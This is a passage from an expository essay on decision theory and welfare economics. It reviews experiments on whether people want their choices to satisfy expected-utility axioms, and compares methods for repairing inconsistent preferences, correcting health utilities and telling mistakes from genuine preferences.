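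The result has since held up in a better experiment, which Humphrey and Kruse published in 2024, with 147 participants and real payments (cited in Bayle, Dubois and Varaine 2026, *Reconsidering mistakes*). It tested Savage's sure-thing principle: if two options give the same prize on certain tickets, those tickets should make no difference to the choice. At first 60 people violated the principle and 87 satisfied it. The violators then read Savage's case for the principle, and everyone else read Allais's case against it. Afterwards 61 people violated it.

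That total doesn't show how many people changed their choices. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it, but half of those 32 had started with the reverse of Allais's pattern, which nobody defends. Of the 87 people who read Allais's argument, 31 adopted the pattern he thought reasonable. Each person read only the case against her own choices, so the experiment doesn't show what people would decide after hearing both sides, but it does suggest that many of them had no settled view about independence. What someone ends up believing may depend on which argument she reads first, just as judgements about moral dilemmas can depend on the order in which people read them.

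### Asking people in advance which rules they want

Nielsen and Rehbeck avoided giving arguments because they wanted people to discover for themselves when their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and each went through three stages.

In the first stage, participants saw rules as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they could let the experimenters apply it for them or choose for themselves. Suppose a participant accepted transitivity and the experimenters later picked that decision for payment. If she chose A over B and B over C, they would give her A rather than C without asking. Accepting a rule she disagreed with could therefore leave her with a lottery she didn't want.

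Some people might accept any rule an experimenter shows them, or accept rules to avoid the effort of choosing. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each axiom. Under reversed transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C must choose C over A. They also added six meaningless rules to make participants less likely to notice that the other rules came in opposing pairs.

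In the second stage, participants made 33 choices among lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose lotteries from earlier studies that were likely to produce violations. In the third stage, they showed each participant every case in which her choices conflicted with a rule she had accepted. She could change her lottery choices, give up the rule, do both, or change nothing.

People accepted the real axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the reversed ones about 10 per cent of the time. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of conflicts that participants handled in each way. In the few remaining conflicts, they made some other change.

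| Rule | What it requires | Accepted the rule (%) | Changed lottery choices (%) | Gave up the rule (%) | Left the conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Choose A over C if you choose A over B and B over C | 83 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Independence | If you choose A over B, keep that order when both are mixed with C | 83 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Branch independence | Ignore what the shared part of two lotteries is | 82 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
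| Dominance | Take the lottery with the better chances of larger prizes | 90 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 83 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 85 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| All six axioms | | about 85 | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| All six reversed rules | | about 10 | 20 | 35 | 33 |

Only transitivity and independence are themselves von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but anyone who maximises expected utility for money will also satisfy the other four.

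Wanting to follow a rule did not make people better at following it. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had rejected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Savage and Milton Friedman claimed in 1952 that people would not deliberately violate axioms they find appealing. They may be right, but people can also violate such axioms without noticing.

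When participants removed a conflict with a real axiom, they kept the axiom and changed their lottery choices about four times out of five. When the conflict was with a reversed rule, they usually gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes in Savage's sense, but warn against treating all of them that way.

The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. Dominance was the most popular rule, yet participants left almost half of their violations of it in place. It is hard to believe that so many of them had a considered objection to better chances of more money. They may not have understood how their choices broke the rule, or they may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to keep a decision for themselves, the share of conflicts they left unresolved rose from 33 per cent at the first opportunity to 65 per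 cent at the last, which looks like fatigue. If so, an unchanged choice is weak evidence that someone stands by it.

### Would people revise their choices to fit any rule?

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online study of independence alone, with 500 participants. Three quarters accepted the axiom and one quarter accepted its reverse. People who accepted independence and then violated it changed their lottery choices in 31 per cent of cases and gave up the axiom in 24 per cent. For people who accepted the reverse and then violated it, the figures were 31 and 22 per cent.

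This is a problem for the view that a revised choice is a corrected one. If people change their choices just as readily to fit an absurd rule, the changes are not evidence that they find independence especially compelling. They may just want to match what they said earlier. The reversed rule appealed mainly to people who had understood the instructions poorly, so their revisions may have been close to random, but this doesn't explain why people who had accepted the real axiom did no better.

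Participants also answered ten puzzles that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit the independence axiom in 36 per cent of cases and gave up the axiom in 17 per cent. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more careful thinkers tended to side with Savage. Nielsen and Rehbeck stress that these are only correlations. People who changed their choices to fit the axiom also responded faster than people who gave it up, which could mean they felt more strongly about it or thought about it less.

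Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data from the original laboratory experiment one axiom at a time. They confirmed that people accept the real axioms far more often than the reversed ones. But people were clearly more willing to revise their choices to follow the real axiom than to follow its reverse for only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues then ran a preregistered online test of irrelevant alternatives with 451 new participants and got the same results as Nielsen and Rehbeck, with smaller effects.

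For some of the other axioms, the absence of a clear difference is only weak evidence that there is none. So few people had accepted the reversed rules that the original experiment recorded only seven violations of reversed consistency and eight of reversed branch independence. A real difference could easily go undetected in samples that small. The evidence is stronger for independence, because the online study recorded 471 violations of the axiom and 216 of its reverse and still found no difference.

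Bayle and colleagues suspect that complexity explains the pattern. Independence, branch independence and dominance all involve mixing lotteries or comparing whole sets of chances, and people may fail to recognise a violation of them even when someone points it out. On this view, Gilboa's test works for transitivity because people can see that they have violated it, but for independence we often can't tell whether they reject the axiom or haven't understood it.

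### Counting people who never wanted the rule

Critics also complained that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look too good. A sensible rule may seem more attractive next to an absurd one, and the experiment didn't show participants why anyone might want to break it. The experiment also gave people a chance to revise only if they had accepted a rule and then broken it, so the figures on revision left out anyone who rejected the rule, broke it and would have stood by her choices.

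Herweg and colleagues redesigned the experiment to meet these objections and ran it in Bonn in 2022, with 237 people in the main part. They dropped the reversed rules and called each axiom a "choice assistant". They let everyone reconsider all their choices, including those that already fitted the axiom, and showed all the choices relevant to an axiom together. They tested transitivity, dominance, branch independence and consistency, but not independence itself.

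They also used lotteries in which regret could give people a reason to violate the axioms. In the following example, one random draw determines the column, and the person gets whatever her chosen lottery pays in that column.

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates to miss out may choose B over A, since A could leave her with €5 when she might have had €14. She may choose C over B, since B could leave her with €3 when she might have had €9. But she may also choose A over C, since C could leave her with €9 when she might have had €24, and her choices then form a circle. When Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden offered 100 people lotteries like these in 1991, 21 per cent chose this way.

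Such a person's preferences need not be circular if it is reasonable to count €9 after missing €24 as a worse outcome than €9 with nothing to regret. So she may stand by her choices and still accept transitivity, because she thinks the experimenters left regret out of their description of the outcomes.

Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person changed her choices to fit the axiom and ended up accepting it, and intentional if she kept violating the axiom and ended up not accepting it. About a quarter of all cases were clearly mistaken or intentional violations, and nearly 70 per cent of these were intentional. The intentional share was 45 per cent for dominance, 73 per cent for transitivity, 75 per cent for consistency and 91 per cent for branch independence.

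They also classified the participants, and report that 24 per cent never violated an axiom, 24 per cent did so only by mistake, and 52 per cent intentionally broke at least one. These percentages leave out more than half of the participants, whose behaviour was too mixed to classify. Of all 237 participants, about 11 per cent never violated an axiom, about 11 per cent did so only by mistake, and about 23 per cent did so only on purpose.

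### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement is about whom to count. Nielsen and Rehbeck excluded people who had turned down an axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. For transitivity it fell from 73 to 43 per cent, which made mistakes and intentional violations about equally common.

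This way of counting makes a large difference in Bonn because many more people there had rejected the axioms. On average, people in Bonn accepted an axiom 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent in Ohio. The axioms may have seemed less obviously right in Bonn without absurd rules for comparison. The two experiments also used the name "consistency" for different rules. In Ohio it meant making the same choice when the same pair came up again, while in Bonn it meant treating two lotteries alike whenever they offer the same prizes with the same chances, even if the prizes fall on different numbers. The Bonn rule is stricter, particularly for someone who cares about regret, and 54 per cent accepted it, compared with 85 per cent for the simpler rule in Ohio. But acceptance of transitivity, which was the same rule in both experiments, was also lower in Bonn, at 68 per cent compared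 with 83 per cent in Ohio.

However, people can turn down a rule without disagreeing with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it anyway, gains little by handing the decision over. People also tend to dislike having others choose for them. In an earlier version of the Bonn paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) presented the experiment as a study of whether people who violate an axiom want to delegate their decisions to someone rational. A person could refuse because she prefers to make her own decisions, even mistaken ones.

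The Bonn experiment counted a violation as intentional if someone turned down an axiom, violated it and then changed nothing. Most intentional violations were of this kind, and only 29 per cent involved a change of mind about the axiom. Some of these people surely meant what they did. Others may have wanted to keep control, failed to see the point of the rule, or wanted to finish the session. The 70 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often people knowingly reject an axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, on the other hand, leaves out some of the people most likely to reject one.

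How the lotteries were displayed mattered less than Herweg and colleagues had expected. They showed another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, which hide the comparisons that might cause regret. Most clear violations of transitivity, consistency and branch independence were still intentional. If regret had been the main reason people stood by their violations, the share that were intentional should have dropped.

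Dominance was the exception. In the main experiment, 52 per cent of participants violated it at least once. With the plain lists, which made the better lottery easy to spot, nobody did. The original layout may have given people a reason to prefer the worse lottery, or just made it hard to see that this lottery was worse. In the second case, some violations that Herweg and colleagues counted as intentional were unintentional.

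### Reconsidering retirement

An adviser usually deals with savings rather than abstract rules about coloured circles. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices that would determine how much they could spend each year after 65. The students faced the same choices in different forms. For example, one screen might show a gamble in two stages, and another might show its overall chances.

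When a student answered two equivalent questions differently, the researchers showed her both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both or differently. She could then change either answer, both or neither. If her choices formed a cycle, they invited her to rank the options, but she could decline.

Benjamin and colleagues presented independence only as six simpler conditions, which students could judge one at a time, and used only chances of 25 and 50 per cent. They repeated the procedure two to four weeks later with students who came back. Among these students, inconsistent answers to equivalent questions fell from 22 to 8 per cent of possible cases, and circular choices fell from 38 to 5 per cent. The students did not become noticeably more or less cautious on average, so the procedure seems to have made their choices more orderly without pushing them towards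 a particular attitude to risk.

Students who are shown that two of their answers conflict may take this as a hint that they ought to make them match. Benjamin and colleagues therefore also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. The students changed these only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for inconsistent pairs. This shows that they weren't changing answers just because they had been asked to look again, but it doesn't rule out the hint, because the consistent pairs contained no conflict for them to notice.

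Students violated only one of the six conditions as often after several rounds of reconsideration as before. It requires that a choice not depend on what might have happened but didn't. Their reason for violating it seems close to the thought behind the Allais choices, that getting nothing is worse for someone who could have had a sure million. This may help explain why people accept most of what independence requires when they see it in small steps, but stand by their Allais choices after hearing Savage's argument. Gustafsson would say that they are still giving weight to a chance that has gone. They could reply that they care about that chance, and the experiment can't show whether they should.

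Benjamin and colleagues connect their method to theories of idealised desire, including Railton's. They suppose that a student's reconsidered choices are closer to what she would want if she deliberated fully and made no errors of reasoning. They admit that getting closer to ideal conditions might not always bring her closer to the preferences she would have in them. They found no sign of choices moving one way and then back over successive rounds, but two sessions allow little time for reflection, and all the students received the same prompts.

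### What an adviser could do with the answers

Of the VNM axioms, transitivity is the one that people most plausibly want to satisfy. Most people accept it in advance, and participants in the Ohio and Cornell studies usually gave up circular choices when they noticed them, though the Bonn results are less favourable. Nadia would probably welcome help resolving her circular preferences. The evidence that people want to satisfy independence is much weaker, so an adviser shouldn't assume that Maya would welcome similar help.

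None of these experiments tested whether people want their preferences to be complete. Nielsen and Rehbeck required participants to choose something every time, so they could not distinguish a preference from indifference or from a gap in the participant's preferences. Benjamin and colleagues assumed completeness and continuity. These experiments therefore give no evidence that Ines would want someone to fill the gap in her preferences between law and the clarinet.

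Some people also want both the rule and the choices that break it. Gilboa and two colleagues argued in 2009 that this is natural, since a person can value a general rule and make an exception to it without giving up either. An adviser would go against something she wants whether he corrected her choices or ignored the rule.

Even if Maya accepted independence, the adviser wouldn't know which of her two choices to change. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, participants who wanted their choices to fit the rule picked from the combinations that did. The adviser could likewise show Maya the pairs of choices that satisfy independence and let her pick one.

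## How could inconsistent preferences be made consistent, and is the result still the person's own?

Letting Maya choose between consistent pairs takes time and is often impossible. A health service deciding whether to pay for an operation can't question every patient until each one's answers are consistent. In such cases, economists often try to work out what people's preferences would be without the supposed errors, so they can still use preferences to measure welfare. They call this preference purification. Beck (2022) points out in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that economists have proposed several ways of doing this but haven't agreed on what a purified preference is.

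### The closest consistent version of a person

Beck suggests imagining another version of the person, whose attitudes meet all the requirements of rationality but are otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. Her purified preferences are the preferences of this imagined version. The requirements concern how attitudes fit together. For example, they rule out contradictory beliefs and circular preferences, and they require someone who intends an end to intend the steps she believes are necessary for it, if she thinks those steps are up to her. It doesn't matter how the imagined version came to meet these requirements. A friend might have pointed out the conflicts and suggested how to remove them.

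The closeness condition matters because a person could become coherent just by having fewer attitudes. If Nadia stopped caring about weather, pay and her sister, her preferences would no longer conflict. Beck therefore allows only the changes that coherence requires. He also wants the other version of Nadia to be coherent in all her attitudes, since resolving one conflict can create another. Putting Oslo last might clash with her plan to pay off a loan within two years. In practice, an adviser can examine only the attitudes that bear on the choice and has to hope that the changes don't conflict with the rest.

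Closeness doesn't settle which of Nadia's three circular preferences to reverse:

| Preference reversed | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Oslo over Lisbon | Lisbon, Leeds, Oslo |
| Lisbon over Leeds | Leeds, Oslo, Lisbon |
| Leeds over Oslo | Oslo, Lisbon, Leeds |

The other three of the six possible orders require two reversals. Choosing an order with the fewest reversals therefore rules them out, but each city comes first in one of the three that remain.

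Nadia may care more about some of her three preferences than others, and it seems wrong to count a passing whim and a deep value as one attitude each. Beck replies that rational requirements usually leave a choice only between attitudes of the same type, such as two intentions. But Nadia's preferences are all of the same type and may still differ in importance. Beck also admits that attitudes are hard to count. Someone who believes there are fewer than nine planets presumably also believes there are fewer than eleven, and it is unclear whether that makes one belief or two. He proposes counting the changes a person would have to make, rather than the attitudes.

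### Counting changes or fitting scores

Preferences between pairs of options are easier to count than beliefs, and *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, by the pseudonymous online writer niplav, uses this to compare ways of repairing inconsistent preferences. Each option is a point, and an arrow runs from a preferred option to the less preferred one. A preference gap is a missing arrow, and indifference is a pair of arrows in opposite directions. One method looks for the strict rankings that require the fewest added or deleted arrows. Filling a gap takes one addition, and reversing a preference takes a deletion and an addition, so all three orders in the table are two changes away from Nadia's preferences.

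Counting changes often produces ties like hers, and does so more often as the number of options grows. niplav generated every possible pattern of arrows for up to five options. With three options, 28 per cent of the patterns had a single closest ranking. With five, only 10 per cent did, and the average pattern had more than nine equally close rankings. In a sample of patterns with seven options, the average was 36. These figures don't show how often actual people would face a tie, because most of the patterns are probably unlike any real person's preferences and many of the ties come from gaps.

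Another method gives each option a score and tries to make the differences between scores match the person's preferences. It uses a technique called HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed for combining incomplete and conflicting ratings. If each of Nadia's preferences counts for one point, the scores should satisfy

s(Lisbon) − s(Leeds) = 1,

s(Leeds) − s(Oslo) = 1,

s(Oslo) − s(Lisbon) = 1.

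No scores can do this, because the left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 3. The method therefore chooses the scores with the smallest total squared error. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 fit the first two equations exactly but miss the third by 3, for a total squared error of 9. Equal scores miss each equation by 1, for a total of 3, the smallest possible. So the method makes Nadia indifferent between all three cities, although she isn't indifferent between any two of them.

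Knowing how strong her preferences are would break the tie, but the two approaches could still disagree. Suppose she would give up £6,000 a year to have Lisbon instead of Leeds, £2,000 to have Leeds instead of Oslo, and £1,000 to have Oslo instead of Lisbon. The obvious repair is to reverse the weakest preference, which gives the order Lisbon, Leeds, Oslo. The three amounts add up to £9,000 of inconsistency, which least squares removes by subtracting £3,000 from each. Lisbon is then £3,000 better than Leeds, but Leeds is £1,000 worse than Oslo, and Oslo is £2,000 worse than Lisbon. This gives the order Lisbon, Oslo, Leeds, which reverses two of her preferences instead of one.

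Surveyors do something similar when they measure differences in height around a loop. The differences should add up to zero, and when they don't, the surveyors spread the error over the measurements. This makes sense because the hills have definite heights. Applying the method to Nadia makes sense in the same way only if her answers are inaccurate reports of consistent values. Jiang and colleagues note that some data are so inconsistent that no overall ranking based on them is reasonable.

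niplav also compared the methods by several criteria, including these:

| Criterion | Fewest changes | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves consistent preferences alone | yes | yes |
| Always gives one answer | no | yes, if ties in the ranking are allowed |
| Quick to calculate with many options | no | yes |
| Keeps every consistent group of preferences in at least one answer | no | no |
| Keeps a clearly better group of options on top | yes | no exception found, but no proof |

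The last criterion is reassuring because, if Nadia prefers all three of these posts to every other post she could get, a repair that makes the fewest changes will never rank any of the others above them.

The fourth criterion also seems reasonable. Someone might rank fruit consistently and cheeses consistently but be inconsistent when comparing fruit with cheese. She would want each of the consistent rankings to survive in at least one of the repaired versions. But niplav proved that no method can always ensure this and return a manageable number of rankings. For example, someone might have ten circles like Nadia's and prefer everything in the first circle to everything in the second, and so on. Each of the largest consistent groups contains two of the three options from every circle, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such groups. Any strict ranking must give up one of the three preferences in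 each circle, so it can preserve at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of the groups. Preserving them all would take at least 58 rankings. With twenty circles, it would take more than 3,300.

In an earlier post, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav acknowledged that which repair is right depends on how we measure distance. In a summary of the project, niplav (2023) adds that the VNM axioms were a convenient target and not necessarily the correct ideal.

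These methods work only for plain options. The scoring method records how much better one outcome is than another, which Owen's preferences among gambles do not allow. If $0 is assigned a value of zero, his choice of a certain $1 million implies that $3 million is worth less than twice as much to him, but his other choice implies that it is worth more than twice as much. niplav found no general method for repairing preferences over gambles. Repairing Owen's requires some theory of what has gone wrong with them.

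### Correcting a patient's answer

Health economists have a theory of this kind. Suppose a patient with chronic back pain can either live with it or have an operation that will restore him to full health with probability p and otherwise kill him. An interviewer varies p until the patient doesn't mind which he gets, which happens at p = 0.9. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, expected utility theory implies that life with back pain has a utility of 0.9. The same procedure, called the standard gamble, gave Nadia's 0.7 for Leeds. Health services use such numbers to compare treatments, counting a year with back pain as nine tenths of a healthy year.

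Other ways of asking give different numbers. In the time trade-off, for example, an interviewer asks how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with back pain, and the answers usually imply a lower utility than the standard gamble does. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed correcting people's answers for the ways they depart from expected utility. They used prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. According to this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point and give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They also give small probabilities more weight than expected utility does, and give large ones less.

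Let u be the utility of living with back pain, and suppose the patient takes that as his reference point. The operation then offers a gain of 1 − u if it succeeds and a loss of u if it kills him. Under expected utility theory, he is indifferent when p(1 − u) = (1 − p)u, which means that u = p. Prospect theory changes the equation to

w⁺(p)(1 − u) = λw⁻(1 − p)u,

and solving for u gives

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)).

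Here w⁺(p) is the weight he gives to the chance of a gain, w⁻(1 − p) is the weight he gives to the chance of a loss, and λ is the number of times more that a loss counts than an equal gain. The correction usually takes all three from estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. They set λ at 2.25 and calculated the weights from

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ equal to 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 90 per cent chance of recovery then has a weight of 0.712, and a 10 per cent chance of death has a weight of 0.170. So

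u = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) ≈ 0.65.

The correction treats two things as errors. The patient gave a 10 per cent chance of death the weight of a 17 per cent chance, while giving his chance of recovery too little weight, and he gave possible losses more than twice the weight of possible gains. Both made him reluctant to have the operation, and the uncorrected calculation wrongly counted this reluctance as evidence that the pain wasn't very bad. Correcting either error alone would lower the utility to about 0.8.

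The corrected utility depends heavily on the reference point. If the patient thinks of himself as already facing death, neither outcome of the operation is a loss, and the corrected utility is 0.71. If he starts from full health, everything else is a loss, and it is 0.83. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, argued for taking the health state as the reference point, so that the operation can bring a gain or a loss, because the question holds that state fixed while the odds vary. They tested all three versions on 43 people's answers about six states of rheumatoid arthritis. The version with death as the reference point agreed best with the time trade-off. But they suspected that the time trade-off also gives utilities that are too high, so they still thought the version with the health state as the reference point might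 be closest to the truth.

Whichever version is right, the correction can lead to advice that the patient would reject. If living with back pain really has a utility of 0.65, he should have the operation even at a 34 per cent risk of death, though he told the interviewer he would accept no more than 10 per cent. Bleichrodt and colleagues meant corrected utilities to guide recommendations only when the biases can't be corrected by talking to the person. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between two ways of asking about gambles. This is some evidence that it removes a distortion, but it doesn't show that the patient would agree he had made a mistake.

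He might have a good reply, such as that losses count for more because they really do hurt more, or that he gives some outcomes extra weight because he thinks they deserve it. *The Corrective Approach* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) discusses both possibilities. Buchak could add that a man who won't risk his life to be rid of back pain may just be more cautious about risk than others. *The Corrective Approach* suggests taking attitudes to risk out of the measurement of health and letting policymakers add them back later if they matter. This may suit a health service, but it doesn't help the patient decide about his own operation.

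The correction also usually applies the same average figures to everyone. It would lower an accurate 0.90 to 0.65 for a patient who already weighed risks as expected utility theory recommends. Researchers can estimate the figures separately for each person, but Lipman and colleagues found that the corrected utilities looked suspiciously low and close together. If a correction pushes every number towards the middle of the scale, different ways of asking will give closer results whether or not those results are right.

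Correcting standard-gamble utilities can greatly change how cost-effective a treatment appears. In an example from Lipman and colleagues, a treatment costs €20,000 a year and cures patients who have moderate trouble walking and some pain. With uncorrected utilities, it costs about €68,000 per healthy year gained. Correction lowers the utility assigned to the patients' condition, so the estimated benefit of curing it rises and the cost per healthy year falls below €37,000. As of 2019, when Lipman and colleagues wrote, no country had adopted such corrections in its guidelines.

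### Keeping only the preferences that survive reframing

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method in 2008. As Beck describes it, they separate a person's options from conditions that can affect her choice without changing those options, and rely only on preferences that hold under all such conditions. In a study that Beck cites, Read and Van Leeuwen offered workers an apple or a chocolate bar, to be delivered at noon a week later. The workers' choices depended on whether the researchers asked them early or late in the afternoon. If a worker would choose the apple at one o'clock and the chocolate at four, Bernheim and Rangel's method leaves the two unranked. If she would choose either of them over a bag of crisps at any hour, the method keeps those preferences.

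Bernheim and Rangel accept that the resulting ranking may be incomplete, so they don't have to decide whether the worker's choice at one o'clock or at four reflects the true self. A purifier who wants a complete ranking does. The same approach would give a range for the patient's utility instead of a single number. Suppose he would accept a 10 per cent risk of death when the surgeon describes the odds of surviving, but only a 5 per cent risk when she describes the odds of dying. If we take his answers at face value, we can say only that living with back pain has a utility between 0.90 and 0.95.

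The method can also deal with Nadia's circle if it includes her choice among all three contracts. Suppose she would take Lisbon. She then chooses Lisbon when all three are available but Oslo when the choice is only between Oslo and Lisbon, so the method leaves those two unranked. It keeps Lisbon over Leeds and Leeds over Oslo. This is the incomplete ranking that Bradley's condition allows, and it removes her preference for Oslo over Lisbon without replacing it with the opposite preference.

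However, the more conditions we consider, the fewer preferences will hold under all of them. Someone also has to decide what counts as a condition and what counts as part of the option. This is easy with the snacks, because they arrive at noon either way, but harder when someone wants chocolate at four because she is hungry then. A preference can also hold under every change of framing and still be a mistake, as with the man with the cherry allergy, who would want the pie at any time of day.

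### Does purification assume a rational agent inside the person?

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that purification depends on a false picture of the mind. As Beck reports their argument, purifiers have to think of a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to recover them by removing the shell. But no plausible psychological theory says that people contain such an agent, and if they don't, there are no purified preferences to recover.

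This fairly describes the health correction. The formula removes the effects of λ and the two weights from the patient's answer and treats what remains as his real opinion of back pain. But he may have no opinion as exact as 0.65, or none that is separate from his feelings about risk.

Infante and colleagues suggested a more modest interpretation, that economists are only tidying their data to fit a model. For example, someone mapping unemployment might assign every job seeker a single location, although some have two homes and others have none. Beck thinks this is harmless for describing the labour market. But adjusting people's preferences to fit a model in order to find out what is good for them imposes the planner's standards on them, and the result may no longer be evidence about their welfare.

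The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we don't need to assume an inner agent to know what someone would prefer if she were rational. He imagined a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for it, but sometimes chooses cake over fruit and immediately regrets it. He argued that we can tell from her concern, knowledge and regret that she would prefer the fruit if she were fully rational, whatever mechanisms in her brain lead her to choose cake. Infante and colleagues answered that the example makes sense only if we assume an inner agent.

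Beck thinks the two sides are using different ideas of rationality. If rationality means forming preferences by correct reasoning, then purifying preferences requires assuming that something in the person carries out that reasoning. But if it means having attitudes that fit together, we only have to compare the attitudes. The woman intends to stay healthy and believes both that this requires choosing the fruit and that the choice is up to her, yet she intends to have the cake. Replacing that one intention removes the conflict. Beck compares this to tidying a room, which we can do without supposing that a tidy room was hidden underneath.

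This seems a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but an inner agent's preferences would be ones that the person actually has, and there would be only one set of them. Beck recognises that his closest consistent version has neither advantage.

If the woman doesn't have the purified preference, it isn't clear why satisfying it would benefit her. Beck answers by treating preferences as evidence of welfare, as Hausman and Michael McPherson did in 2009. On their view, a person's preferences are a good but fallible guide to what benefits her when they concern her own welfare, rest on the relevant facts and are free of rational flaws. Something can then be good for her whether or not she wants it, and the preferences of a more coherent version of her might help us find out what is good for her. Beck also needs the principle that if those preferences are a good guide to the coherent woman's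 welfare, they are a good guide to the actual woman's too. One might object that if we give the actual woman an apple, she will swap it for a chocolate bar and perhaps pay extra. Beck replies that the apple may still be better for her, and that we should try to persuade her instead of simply handing it over.

Beck doesn't argue directly for this principle, but he finds it plausible given what people commonly agree about welfare. He does argue that preferences have to be coherent to be a reliable guide, partly because "better than" is transitive. If Nadia's preferences are circular, they can't all be right about which city is better for her. That is a good reason to distrust them, but not much reason to trust a repaired version. We can make three witnesses' conflicting stories agree by changing one of them, but we won't know any more about what happened. Subjectivists such as Railton also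 can't use this reply, because they think that a person's idealised wants make things good for her.

The other problem is that different changes can tie. The woman could also become coherent with just one change by giving up her intention to stay healthy. Beck suggests that this would probably create conflicts with her other attitudes. Where a tie remains, he would settle it with something nearly everyone accepts about welfare, such as that health is usually good for people. If she coherently preferred a diet full of cake, he would count that as stronger evidence than the general truth about health, which he would use only when her preferences are evenly balanced.

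Beck's method works quite well for the cake case but less well for Nadia's, because no truism about welfare settles whether a teacher should put sunshine, her sister or her salary first. An adviser who thinks family matters most might choose Leeds for her, but that choice would reflect his values rather than hers. The method seems most useful where common sense already points to an answer.

Purified preferences can also change quickly. Beck allows that one more slice of cake might settle the woman's preference for cake and remove the conflict in her attitudes. The closest consistent version of her would then be her actual self, and the best evidence would favour cake, though it favoured fruit an hour earlier. Beck accepts this and says that whether to act on the earlier evidence is a separate question. This is a reason for caution, because someone can become consistent by giving in to a habit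 as well as by overcoming it.

### How to tell a mistake from a preference

An adviser who wants to correct only mistakes has to find them first. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information and aims as the person, and could always work out the best option, would have chosen differently. A person might misunderstand her options, fail to work out which one best serves her aims, or have the wrong aims. They doubt that anyone could prove that a person's aims are wrong. If she understands everything about a choice and picks what best serves her aims, it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that she should have had different ones. People who claim to have such evidence are often describing a consequence that the person overlooked.

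They compared three methods of diagnosis in experiments with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. Much of the analysis concerns the pattern in Owen's choices between $1 million and $3 million, which economists call the common ratio effect. The methods gave conflicting results:

- Checking whether people understood the options gave no reason to think that the pattern was a mistake. But when Bernheim and colleagues tried this method on tasks that had right answers, it missed a substantial share of the choices that were definitely wrong.
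- Asking people how confident they were, and treating low confidence as a sign of error, implied that the people who did not choose like Owen were the ones making mistakes.
- Giving people tasks that looked like the gambles but involved no risk, so that the same pattern would clearly be an error, implied that Owen's pattern was the mistake.

Bernheim and colleagues then found that participants who reported low confidence often didn't think they had chosen badly. Some were unsure whether the gamble would pay off, and others were nearly indifferent between the options. In the tasks without risk, many participants hadn't noticed that there was no risk. When the researchers made this clearer, or looked only at participants who had understood it, Owen's pattern became much weaker in those tasks but stayed strong in the real gambles. The explanations for what remained of the pattern in the riskless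 tasks gave no reason to call the choices between gambles mistaken.

None of this shows that Owen's preferences are reasonable, because checking what people understand misses too many errors. But it weakens one recent argument that they are mistakes. It also matters for the patient, because prospect theory explains Owen's pattern largely by the way people weight probabilities, which is one of the two things the health correction removes as error. Bernheim and colleagues think calling a sound choice mistaken is worse than missing a bad one, since the label can justify overruling someone. By that standard, economists don't yet have enough evidence to correct a patient's attitude to risk without asking him.

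Better diagnosis would not be enough for Nadia, who may already understand all three contracts. Any of the three closest orders could be her own if she settled on it after seeing the conflict, but an adviser who picks one for her has no basis for calling it hers. An interviewer could explain to the patient that a utility of 0.65 would commit him to accepting an operation with a one-in-three risk of death. If this still horrifies him once he understands where the figure came from, it would be hard to argue that the correction had revealed what he really wanted.

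## Which changes to their own preferences would agents endorse?

If an adviser can't tell which repaired ranking is Nadia's own, he could ask her whether she approves of the repair. Her approval is called prior endorsement if she gives it before the repair and later endorsement if she gives it afterwards. Her answers may differ, because the repair can alter the preferences she uses to judge it.

### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

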